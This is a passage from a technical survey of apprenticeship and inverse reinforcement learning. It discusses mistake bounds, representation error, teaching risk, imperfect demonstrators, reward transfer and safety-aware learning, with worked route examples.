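The newer algorithm of Gupta and colleagues also applies to this problem, because uₜ cancels. With weights between −1 and 1, their theorem limits Σ eₜ to about 6.4d. Each mistake adds at least ε/2 to this sum, so the learner makes at most 12.75d/ε mistakes. Compared with the ellipsoid method's bound, this is slightly worse for 16 states (about 3,800) but much better for 101 states (25,500 rather than 135,000). For very small ε, the ellipsoid method has the better bound.

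Neither bound guarantees that the learner identifies w*. If the same environment repeats with uₜ = 0, one demonstration lets the learner behave optimally from then on, but w* remains as ambiguous as in Abbeel and Ng's setting. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find every entry of w* by binary search. It uses an environment where the expert can either stay in each state or move to the reference state, and adjusts uₜ until the expert's preference changes. It tests all the states at once, so five demonstrations determine every entry to within 0.05, however many states there are.

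In practice, a demonstration is usually a single trajectory. Amin and colleagues argue that the expert should start from the state where the learner made its mistake, because a trajectory from the task's usual starting state might never reach it. A single trajectory is also noisy, so their learner combines a batch of corrections before cutting the ellipsoid, and the bound on mistakes grows to roughly d²/ε².

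### What the learner needs instead of a fixed environment

Abbeel and Ng's learner receives its demonstrations at the start and then acts alone, but only in the environment where the expert acted. The learners in this section can face a new set of choices every time, but they need to keep seeing what the expert chooses. In Amin and colleagues' setting, the expert demonstrates only after mistakes but still has to check every policy.

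The expert does not have to be optimal. Cai and colleagues point out that their bound on the gap to the expert needs only w*·δₜ ≥ 0, meaning the expert's choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation in every round. When a resident proposes something better than the physician's choice, this condition fails and the correction points the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues state that if such violations add up to C, measured along the unit vectors vₜ, the regret bound grows by a constant times C, and the learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

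Mistakes can occur at any time even when total regret is finite. If route C closes only after the expert has left, a learner with the estimate (0.55, 0.45) takes A every day from then on, and nothing corrects it.

If the sets of choices are independent draws from one distribution, the learner can stop consulting the expert after T rounds. It then picks one of its past estimates at random, as the learner of Joshi and colleagues does with its weights. Each estimate depended only on earlier rounds, so its expected loss on a new set equals its expected loss in the round where the learner used it. The expected loss of the randomly picked estimate on a new set is therefore at most R_T/T, or about 0.05 for 15 features and 1,000 rounds. This argument does not cover changes after the expert leaves, such as a permanent road closure, because the new sets then come from a different distribution.

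## When the true reward is outside the assumed class

The guarantee for feature matching covers every reward that is a weighted sum of the learner's features. A real driver may also care about something that no feature records, such as noise or a smooth ride. The learner can then match the expert's feature expectations exactly and still earn less true reward than the expert.

### What the missing part of the reward can cost

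Split the true reward into a part the class can express and a remainder:

R*(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s).

The representation error is the largest absolute value of e(s) over all states, for the weights w in the class that make this largest value as small as possible. Write it as ‖e‖∞. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[ e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + … ].

The second term is at most ‖e‖∞/(1−γ) in size, because no e(s) exceeds ‖e‖∞. It can be positive for the expert and negative for the learner, so a learner within ε of the expert's feature expectations has a gap of at most

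ε + 2‖e‖∞/(1−γ).

Two policies with equal feature expectations can differ in return by the entire last term if one spends all its time in states where e(s) = ‖e‖∞ and the other in states where e(s) = −‖e‖∞. More demonstrations reduce ε but not this term.

Abbeel and Ng describe the effect as a "graceful degradation of performance" and give the extra loss as O(‖e‖∞). That notation omits the factor 2/(1−γ), which is 200 when γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 per step can lower the return by 2. Syed and Schapire state the factor explicitly in their theorem on MWAL. Multiplying returns by 1−γ to normalize them reduces the term to 2‖e‖∞, but Abbeel and Ng state their guarantee for unnormalized returns.

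For MWAL, a feature whose true weight is negative also causes representation error, because the class contains only non-negative weights that sum to 1. Suppose a taxi driver likes speed but wants to be near pedestrians, who may need a ride, so the true weights on speed and clearance are (0.5, −0.5). In a state with both features, the true reward is 0, while every reward in the class gives 1. The representation error is therefore 1, which is so large that the guarantee no longer ensures anything about performance.

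The bound is often pessimistic. If ρ_E(s) and ρ(s) are the expert's and the learner's expected discounted visits to state s, the remainder contributes exactly Σ (ρ_E(s) − ρ(s))·e(s) to the gap. A remainder that is the same in every state cancels, and states where ρ_E(s) = ρ(s), including those that neither visits, contribute nothing.

### A route that looks the same

This example adds a fourth route, F, to routes A, B and C. The expert also values quiet streets, which the learner's features do not record. The true weights are 0.4 on speed, 0.4 on clearance from pedestrians and 0.2 on quiet.

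| Route | Speed | Clearance | Quiet (unrecorded) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The expert takes C. For the learner, C and F have identical feature expectations, so F passes the stopping test with a distance of zero, but a learner that takes F has a gap of 0.16. If every combination of the three features occurs in some state, the representation error is 0.2 and the bound allows a gap of up to 0.4.

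The demonstrations show which streets the expert used, but the learner loses this information when it reduces each trajectory to two averages. A learner that copied the expert's turns would take C. The maximum-entropy method would choose C and F equally often, because they have the same score under any weights, and would halve the gap to 0.08.

### Features in the wrong units

A reward can be a weighted sum of the features and still be outside the class if it needs weights that are too large. Neu and Szepesvári claim in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first presented in 2007) that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the learner's features have the same scale as the true ones.

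Their example has two features, both with a true weight of √2/2. The expert's feature expectations are (0, b) with b > 0, and the learner's are (−ε, b), so the distance between them is ε. (The printed version gives the learner 0 on the second feature, but the distance would then exceed ε and their next formula would not follow.) Now multiply the features in the true reward by λ₁ and λ₂. The learner's return divided by the expert's becomes

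1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·(ε/b),

which falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows.

The objection is correct for this ratio, but Abbeel and Ng bound a difference. After rescaling, the true weights on the learner's own features are λ₁w₁ and λ₂w₂, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

gap ≤ ε·√((λ₁w₁)² + (λ₂w₂)²).

So the guarantee still holds, but with the bound multiplied by the length of the rescaled weights. If that length is 1, the gap is at most ε however unequal λ₁ and λ₂ are. The ratio of returns still diverges, because the expert's return shrinks towards zero. This ratio is also a poor measure in general, since adding the same constant to every reward changes it without affecting any decision.

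Units still matter when choosing ε. Suppose a sensor divides the speed feature by 10, recording 1 as 0.1. True weights of (0.5, 0.5) become (5, 0.5) on the recorded features, with a length of about 5. A mismatch of 0.03 in the recorded speed is a mismatch of 0.3 in the original units, which can lower the true reward by 0.15. If the match is exact, the units make no difference.

In Neu and Szepesvári's sailing problem, the feature for sailing into the wind has a weight of −100,000, while the other five have weights between −1 and −4. Dividing all the weights by about 100,000 brings them into Abbeel and Ng's class, but a gap of 0.001 then corresponds to 100 units on the original scale. A learner could stay within that gap and still choose badly among the courses that avoid sailing into the wind.

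Neu and Szepesvári propose adjusting the reward weights by gradient descent until the resulting policy takes the same actions as the expert. Their preferred version uses natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy instead of the weights, so the units of the weights matter much less. They compared it with the max-margin algorithm on a 10×10 grid with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. The table gives the average errors.

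| Features given to the learner | Max-margin | Natural gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Linearly transformed | 0.070 | 0 |
| Perturbed | 0.247 | 0.016 |

The transformation multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix, so the true reward was still a weighted sum of the transformed features. The perturbation added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, after which the true reward generally can't be written as a weighted sum of the features.

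These errors are squared differences between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. Natural gradients minimize this measure directly, while feature matching is not guaranteed to reduce it. A policy can choose different actions from the expert and still earn almost as much reward, as the mixture at (0.58, 0.57) does. The table is therefore evidence that natural gradients copy the expert's actions better, but it does not show how much reward either learner lost.

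The max-margin results also varied widely. With the original features, their deviation was 0.148, about three times the mean of 0.047, so the rise in the mean to 0.070 is weak evidence of sensitivity to scale. The rise to 0.247 is larger, and occurred even though Neu and Szepesvári scored the best max-margin policy from the first 100 iterations.

### Teaching risk

A learner with missing features or wrong units observes the world differently from the expert. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe this difference with a matrix A, which may drop, rescale or blend features. The true reward is w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1, but the learner observes only Aφ(s).

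A mismatch in the true feature expectations is invisible to the learner if A maps it to zero. The teaching risk r measures how much reward can depend on such a mismatch:

r = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1.

This is the length of the part of w* that lies in the invisible directions. It is 0 if the learner can observe everything the reward depends on, and 1 if it can observe nothing relevant.

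If the learner's policy is within ε of the expert's feature expectations as the learner sees them, the gap is less than

ε/σ + r·D,

where D is the largest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A changes the length of a vector perpendicular to the invisible directions. To prove this, split the true mismatch into an invisible part and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is shorter than ε/σ, since otherwise the learner would see a mismatch of at least ε, and it changes the return by no more than its length. The invisible part is no longer than D, and it changes the return by at most r times its length.

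The sensor that records speed at a tenth of its size has σ = 0.1, which multiplies the tolerance by ten. The random matrices in Neu and Szepesvári's transformation are invertible, so they add no teaching risk, but their σ can be small. In the four-route example, A drops the third feature. Scaling the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), and r equals the third weight, 0.33. Routes C and F differ by 0.8 in that feature, so the gap is 0.33·0.8 ≈ 0.27, or 0.16 in the original units.

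The learner cannot compute r, because that requires w*. Haug and colleagues prove that if r is positive and the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, an optimal expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, which might serve as a warning. In an MDP with finitely many states, this set has corners, and an expert at a corner can still look optimal when r is positive. Route C looks optimal, for example, because it is as good as any other route when the learner weights speed and clearance equally.

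When the teaching risk is high, matching a better demonstration can leave the learner with a worse policy. Haug and colleagues consider five cells in a row with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent moves one cell left or right at each step, and the learner observes only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The teaching risk is 1. An optimal expert goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step while alternating. The mirror-image policy looks identical to the learner but averages −0.75. If the expert instead alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbor, it averages 0.25, and the worst deterministic policy that matches it averages −0.25.

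Haug and colleagues also ran the projection algorithm on 20×20 grids with 100 true features. The learner saw between 1 and 100 combinations of these features, set by random matrices. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well despite a fairly high risk, so the bound is, in their words, "overly conservative in general". High risk hurt performance less when γ was larger, because with little discounting a learner that can recognize one distant good state has time to reach it.

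An expert who knows w* and A can lower the risk by giving the learner another feature, for instance by installing a sensor on a car. Haug and colleagues tested a teacher that repeatedly adds whichever of 70 features reduces r the most. Its learners did significantly better than learners given random features, and slightly worse than learners whose teacher simulated the training for every remaining feature and picked the best. Simulating the training takes far more computation and requires knowing the learner's algorithm.

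### One feature for everything

A designer who doesn't know which features are missing could keep adding features until every state–action pair has its own. Any reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and the representation error is zero if the class allows large enough weights.

The feature expectations of a policy are now its expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. Ho and colleagues require the learner to do at least as well as the expert under every cost. When the cost of each pair can vary freely, only a policy with the same expected visits as the expert can do this. These visits determine the action probabilities in every state the expert reaches, so a learner that matches every feature expectation copies the expert's behavior in those states.

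Apprenticeship learning then becomes imitation, and the mixture at (0.58, 0.57) no longer counts as a match. The learner also loses a way to generalize. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, the regional features imply that all 256 cells of a region are equally good, so the learner can apply what it observes in one cell to the others. With a feature for each cell, it has to observe the expert's visits to each one. It still has an advantage over behavioral cloning because it knows the transition probabilities and, after a random slip, can plan a way back to the states the expert visits.

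Smaller enlargements of the class have the same effect to a lesser degree. Adding rewards cannot reduce a given policy's worst-case gap, because the maximum is taken over more rewards. A designer who enlarges the class to lower the representation error gives up some accuracy on the recorded features.

### How many demonstrations a larger class needs

Abbeel and Ng's sample bound grows slightly faster than the number of features k, while the bound based on the largest mismatch grows only with log k. The table shows both bounds for the gridworld, with the normalized tolerance and the failure probability each set to 0.05.

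| One feature for each | k | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Largest-mismatch bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 64 | 400,000 | 6,300 |
| Cell | 16,384 | 176 million | 10,700 |
| Cell and action | 65,536 | 775 million | 11,800 |

In the last column, adding features requires few extra demonstrations, provided the absolute weights still sum to at most 1. A reward of 0.5 throughout a region needs one weight of 0.5 with regional features, but 256 weights of 0.5 with a feature for each cell. If the absolute regional weights sum to 1, the absolute cell weights for the same reward sum to 256. To keep the guarantee for that reward, the learner would have to estimate each entry 256 times as accurately, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 65,000 times as many demonstrations.

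More recent theory makes the role of the weights explicit. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study a learner that sees the features of the expert's states but not the expert's actions. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of

W²/(ε(1−γ))²

expert samples, where W is the largest Euclidean length the weights may have. Each sample is a single feature vector, not a whole trajectory. The number of features does not appear.

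Replacing regions by cells multiplies the Euclidean length of the weights by √256 = 16, so the bound rises by a factor of 256. If the reward in each of the 16,384 cells can be any number between −1 and 1, W² is 16,384, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Moulin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound's dependence on W, ε and γ in the worst case. Their proof uses an environment with two states, so it doesn't rule out a smaller bound for some large classes.

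Their learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to run trials in the environment. The number of trials in their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of features, including those that describe the transitions, and they prove that it must grow at least linearly. Shani and colleagues make a related point about the older theory, whose bounds are independent of the number of states only because they assume both a linear reward and a known or perfectly simulated environment.

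A designer can therefore add plausible features without needing many more demonstrations, provided the total weight stays bounded. In the route problem, adding quiet as a third feature raises the largest-mismatch bound from about 3,500 demonstrations to 3,800 and lets the learner tell C from F. The class requires many demonstrations when every state can have its own unrestricted reward.

Experiments with few demonstrations are less encouraging about irrelevant features. In a highway test by Levine and colleagues with many irrelevant features, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was 0.202 from the law-abiding expert's feature expectations. A method that constructs and selects its own features came within 0.025 and disagreed with the expert's actions only 22.9% of the time. An irrelevant feature may separate the expert from the learner by chance on the training road and so receive a weight that is misleading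 on the new road used for testing.

Adding features automatically did not solve the problem. A version of maximum margin planning that builds new features as it trains disagreed with the expert 27.2% of the time, about as often as the plain version. When Levine and colleagues started it from a speed feature they knew to be relevant, disagreement fell to 24.1% and the average speed equaled the expert's. But in the videos, the car sometimes sped in the right lane, which the law-abiding expert avoided.

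### Assuming something about the policy instead

A learner can avoid representation error by assuming nothing about the reward, but it then has to assume something else. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) describes work in which the learner knows a class of policies that contains the expert's. If these policies are deterministic and linear in d features, on the order of H²d/ε expert samples are enough for tasks of H steps, where ε is the error tolerance. This number grows more slowly than 1/ε² as ε shrinks, but the learner has to see the expert's actions. The paper's own method replaces the assumption about the expert with one about the environment, which is that the long-run values of actions have a known form under every policy.

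A learner that assumes a finite list of candidate rewards, as in the work on learning from correct answers, needs few demonstrations. But it can fail abruptly if the true reward is not on the list, because the demonstrations may then rule out every candidate.

Assumptions about the policy can fail too. A self-driving car that cannot recognize a traffic officer's hand signals cannot follow a human driver's policy at every intersection. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, analyze learners whose policy class does not contain the expert's policy. When the transition probabilities are known and the class is finite, their method selects a policy whose gap is at most

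(3/(1−γ))·min ‖d_π − d_E‖₁

plus a sampling error that grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. Here d_π and d_E are the normalized visits of a policy and of the expert to each state–action pair, and the minimum is over the policies in the class. This bound holds for any reward between 0 and 1, so it has no term for representation error. The term for the missing policy has the same dependence on the horizon. With γ = 0.99, a class whose best policy differs from the expert by 0.01 in total visits allows a gap of 3, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

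## Imperfect experts, changed environments and risk

Even if the features capture the whole reward, matching the expert guarantees little when the expert performs badly, when the environment changes after the demonstrations, or when a rare accident matters more than the average trip.

### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

A learner that matches the expert exactly has the same regret as the expert, so it needs other information to do better. Syed and Schapire's algorithm uses the signs of the features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) uses declared limits on how bad each demonstrator is.

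They consider several demonstrators in one known MDP, none of whom has to be optimal. For demonstrator k, the learner has the normalized expected visits d_k to every state–action pair and an upper bound ε_k on the demonstrator's regret. A reward r is feasible if

max r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k,

where the maximum is over the visits d of all policies. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state–action pairs, which fixes the units of ε_k. By linear programming duality these conditions become linear inequalities, so a solver can search the feasible set without listing policies. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. It removes at least one reward exactly when its declared bound is below its largest regret under the rewards that are still feasible.

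Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and one driver always takes route A while another always takes route B. Each earns 0.5, while route C would earn 0.6, so each has a regret of 0.1. The table shows which weights on speed are feasible if both drivers have the same declared bound.

| Declared bound | Feasible weights on speed | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | – |
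| 0.10 | 0.5 | C |
| 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.55 | C |
| 0.20 | 0.4 to 0.6 | C, tied with A or B at the ends |
| 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.65 | A, B or C |

The first driver's bound excludes low weights on speed, and the second driver's excludes high ones. With a bound of 0.15, the learner plans route C, which neither driver took. The feasible weights also don't depend on how many trips each driver contributes, whereas MWAL would return a mixture worth 0.54 here if the first driver supplied 80% of the data.

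The theory requires the declared bounds to be large enough not to exclude the rewards the learner is looking for. A bound of 0.05 would exclude them here. Kim and colleagues ask how much regret the truly optimal policy can have under a feasible reward. Their first theorem shows that this regret is at most the distance between the optimal policy's visits and those of some mixture of demonstrators, plus the mixture's average declared bound. If routes A and B share no roads with C, the distance is 2, and the theorem gives no useful limit because regret can never exceed 1.

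Their main theorem does not need a demonstrator close to the optimal policy. Take any reward r̃ under which the truly optimal policy has a regret above δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′, under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, such that:

- demonstrator k's regret under r′ is at most ε_k and no more than δ below it;
- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

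If this holds for every such r̃, the optimal policy's regret is at most δ under all feasible rewards. Demonstrator k's regret under r̃ is the sum of the optimal policy's regret, which is more than δ, and that policy's lead over the demonstrator, which is more than ε_k − δ. The total exceeds ε_k, so r̃ is not feasible.

In the route example with bounds of 0.2, the driver who takes B has a regret of exactly 0.2 under the reference weights (0.6, 0.4). Changing the weights to r̃ = (0.65, 0.35) makes C worse than A by 0.05 and raises C's lead over B to 0.25. The driver's regret is then 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, which exceeds the bound and rules out r̃.

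The theorem does not limit the learner's own regret, because a constant reward is always feasible and a planner using it could return any policy. Kim and colleagues therefore select the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a policy known to be poor. They also prove that if δ is zero, a reward in the interior of the feasible set favors only the policies that the optimal policy's behavior cannot rule out. In the route example, any weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to C.

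The declared bounds are also only upper limits on regret. If both drivers took C when the true weight on speed was 0.7, a weight of 0.5 would stay feasible and C would still look optimal. The method can improve on the demonstrators when they make different mistakes, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share. Someone must also know roughly how bad each demonstrator is, in units of an unknown reward. When nobody does, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds like any other training parameter.

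The first experiment used a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy had an average regret of 0.389 under the inferred reward. With 20 demonstrators this fell to 0.043, while a maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score their answers. The model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five, compared with 50% for a constant reward. Both experiments measure how well the inferred reward ranks optimal behavior, but no results are reported for how well a policy trained on that reward performs.

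### Closing the expert's route

Suppose the expert is optimal and always takes route C, and the route closes after the expert has left. The weights (0.45, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.45) both fit the demonstrations, but with C closed, the best route is B under the first and A under the second. Planning with the wrong weights gives a regret of 0.10. The table shows the regret of three choices across all the weights consistent with the demonstrations.

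| Choice after the closure | w₁ = 0.4 | w₁ = 0.45 | w₁ = 0.5 | w₁ = 0.55 | w₁ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A and B equally often | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The worst regret is 0.20 for either route alone and 0.10 for the even mixture, and no other mixture does better. Feature matching also returns the even mixture, because (0.5, 0.5) is the closest reachable point to the expert's (0.6, 0.6). But the original guarantee no longer holds, because the learner earns 0.1 less than the expert did under all of these weights.

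The table requires the learner to know the whole feasible set. Kim and colleagues credit Metelli and colleagues' papers from 2021 and 2023 with treating the estimation of this set as a separate problem and analyzing how much data it takes. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) raises two difficulties. The set contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can output them all. Learning it efficiently also requires knowing which actions the expert would take in every state, including states the expert never visits. The paper instead assigns each reward outside the set its own error, rather than treating them all as equally wrong. After an expert takes C, a weight on speed of 0.61 is then a much smaller error than a weight of 0.99. This makes estimation easier, but every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 still fits perfectly, so the learner cannot determine whether to take A or B.

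### Rewards that transfer to new environments

An expert who sometimes takes the other routes shows the learner how those routes compare. Suppose the expert chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(value/0.1), where 0.1 is the "temperature" that controls how random the choices are. If the true weights are (0.45, 0.55), the expert takes C on 55% of trips, B on 33% and A on 12%. The learner can infer that B is better than A and take it when C closes. This works because the expert takes a route less often when its value is lower.

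Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts of this kind in MDPs. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if planning with it in each one gives a regret of at most ε under the true reward. Their regret includes the bonus for acting randomly.

In an MDP, even full knowledge of such an expert's policy leaves an ambiguity in the reward called potential shaping. If each state s has a number ψ(s), we can add ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)] to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state. Over a whole trajectory the expected additions cancel except for ψ(s₀), so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the expert's behavior stays the same. Because the average over s′ depends on the transition probabilities, the same additions no longer cancel in another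 environment and may favor the wrong policy.

Watching the expert in two environments rules out any change to the reward that would alter the expert's behavior in either one. Cao and colleagues require the two environments to differ sufficiently, which is enough if the learner knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is too weak for a learner with finite data. Their example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. These environments satisfy Cao and colleagues' condition for any β above zero, but if β is small, both experts look almost optimal under the true reward multiplied by −1. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state,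 planning with this reversed reward encourages it to leave.

Their theorem replaces the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the reward changes that are invisible in the two environments, apart from constants. If each expert's regret under the learned reward is at most ε̂, the reward is ε-transferable to every environment with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the MDP and on how random the expert is. When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. With demonstrations from only one environment, they prove a weaker result, which covers only environments with similar transition probabilities.

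The constants in the bound are enormous. For the usual entropy bonus, they include the factor exp(2R/((1−γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the temperature. With R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. It grows without limit as the expert becomes less random, so the theorem does not cover the expert who always takes C. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case bounds. In gridworld tests with 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert, transfer improved with larger angles, as the theorem predicts.

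Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the regret in a new environment, assuming that the reward is linear in known features and the expert's temperature is known. The bound has two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. More demonstrations don't reduce the second, which comes from parts of the reward that affect behavior in the new environment but in none of the environments available for demonstrations.

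The experiments compare learned rewards with learned policies. Each method learned from 100 trajectories in small random MDPs and was then tested in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst regret for two collections of ten training environments, one in which all the environments differ strongly from one another and one in which some are much more alike than others.

| What the learner transfers | All strongly different | Unevenly different |
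|---|---|---|
| Reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Cloned policy from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward from ten environments, used in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Robust policy from several environments | 0.049 | 0.245 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. Learning a reward clearly helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments, and even then regret remained large for the collection whose environments differed unevenly. This is evidence against the common argument that a reward automatically transfers better than a policy.

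### Unknown or mismatched transition probabilities

The learner may also be wrong about how the environment responds to its actions. Abbeel and Ng assume the transition probabilities are known, but Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate them from the expert's trajectories. The learner uses these estimates only for state–action pairs the expert visits often. In its model, every other pair leads to a "dead state".

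This model is deliberately pessimistic. The expert rarely leaves the well-estimated region, so the expert's return in the model is close to the real one. Other policies can't have a much higher return in the model than in reality, because the model replaces everything unfamiliar with a bad outcome. So a policy that nearly matches the expert in the model also does so in reality. The argument depends on knowing the signs of the features, since no state can be the worst under both a reward and its negation.

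The pessimistic learner needs many demonstrations. The number grows as |S|³|A|/ε³ times a logarithm, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Without its unknown constant factor, this formula gives about ten billion trajectories for a grid with 100 states and four actions, with ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. The original bound did not depend on the number of states. The pessimistic learner also never finds out whether an unfamiliar road is better, because it avoids every road the expert avoided.

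A different problem arises when the expert and the learner have different equipment, such as two cars with different brakes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that matches how often the expert visits each state, although the expert's actions have different effects. They compare it with an ideal learner that matches an optimal expert in the learner's own environment. Their reward depends only on the state, so the ideal learner is itself optimal, and the difference between the two is the first learner's regret. It is at most

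γ·R_max·D/(1−γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. To calculate D, take the sum of the absolute differences between the two environments' transition probabilities for each state and action, and use the largest of these sums.

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is 9,900·D. If at most half a percent of the probability moves to other states, D is 0.01 and the bound is 99, while the largest possible return is 100. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so a better proof could not remove the square of 1−γ. They suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator must be. Limiting the bound on normalized regret to 0.05 would require a D of about 0.0005.

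An exact match may not exist. Viano and colleagues base their condition for existence on whether a system of linear equations for the action probabilities has a solution. As stated, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the equations allow negative probabilities. Suppose the learner's two actions reach the goal 40% and 60% of the time, while the expert reached it 80% of the time. The values −1 and 2 solve the equations, but they are not valid probabilities, so no policy can match the expert.

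One remedy for a mismatch between the expert's and learner's environments is to train the learner against an opponent who takes over with some probability at each step. This is equivalent to preparing for the worst transition probabilities within a certain distance of the learner's own, and it does not require access to the expert's environment. The reported performance under mismatch is more stable than the standard method's. The designer still has to decide how large a mismatch to prepare for.

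### Equal averages and unequal disasters

Feature expectations are averages, so they may not show how harm is distributed across trips. Suppose a feature is 1 while the car is touching another car. One policy scrapes other cars for 1% of every trip. Another drives perfectly on 99 trips out of 100 and spends the entire hundredth trip wrecked against another car. Both have a normalized feature expectation of 0.01, so they have the same expected reward under every reward function that is linear in this feature. Someone who considers the wreck much worse than 100 scrapes needs a different feature or a different objective.

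A brief disaster can have little effect on a policy's feature expectations. Suppose a feature is 1 only in the step when a crash happens. With γ = 0.99, a crash in the first step adds 1 to the discounted sum, or 0.01 after normalization. A learner that crashes once on every trip can therefore stay within a normalized tolerance of 0.05 of an expert who never crashes. After 500 steps, a crash adds only 0.0066 even before normalization. The performance guarantee still holds, but only because no weight in Abbeel and Ng's class exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the largest possible penalty for a crash is the same as for one step in the wrong lane.

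The designer can make crashes more visible by keeping the feature at 1 for the rest of the trajectory after a crash. An early crash then adds nearly 1 to the normalized sum, so matching limits the probability of early crashes. But limiting it to one in 1,000 requires a tolerance of 0.001. With 15 features, the largest-mismatch bound then requires about 13 million demonstrations. To check only whether the expert crashes, about 3,000 independent trips without a crash are enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in 1,000, provided the expert hasn't left out any failed trips.

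A mixed policy can also be dangerous even when its averages are acceptable. For example, it could choose a careful driver on 99% of trips and a driver who always crashes on the other 1%. The learner can't just keep the best policy in the mixture, because which one is best depends on the unknown reward. Converting the mixture into a single stochastic policy preserves the expected visits to every state, including wrecks, so it spreads the risk across trips without reducing it.

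### Safety-aware apprenticeship learning

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) directly limits the probability of a disaster. In its example, an agent crosses an 8×8 grid that contains some unsafe cells, going from one corner to the opposite one and moving at random 20% of the time. The expert follows the optimal policy for the true reward but still has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

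The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The same number of random trips by this expert would have included about 2,460 failures, so the demonstrations were not a representative sample. Zhou and Li chose this setup because people tend to demonstrate successes, especially when a failure would destroy the equipment. Abbeel and Ng's method learned that the goal was valuable but treated the unsafe cells like other low-reward cells. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one. Zhou and Li's version of the algorithm returns the planner's last policy, which the matching guarantee doesn't cover, so this failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

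Their own algorithm adds a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event under a given policy. The designer marks the unsafe cells and sets a limit p* on the probability of entering one within 64 steps. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. The planner proposes a policy for the current reward weights, and the model checker calculates its probability of entering an unsafe cell.
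2. If the probability is within the limit, the policy joins the list of candidates.
3. Otherwise, the model checker returns a counterexample, a small set of unsafe trajectories whose combined probability exceeds p*.
4. The learner chooses new weights that separate the expert from the candidates and the candidates from the counterexamples.

The counterexamples supply the failures missing from the expert's demonstrations. Step 4 adds a second margin to the max-margin problem and weights the two margins with an adjustable factor.

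| Policy | Chance of entering an unsafe cell |
|---|---|
| Expert | 24.6% |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 82.6% |
| Safety-aware, p* = 20% | 19.0% |
| Safety-aware, p* = 5% | 4.2% |

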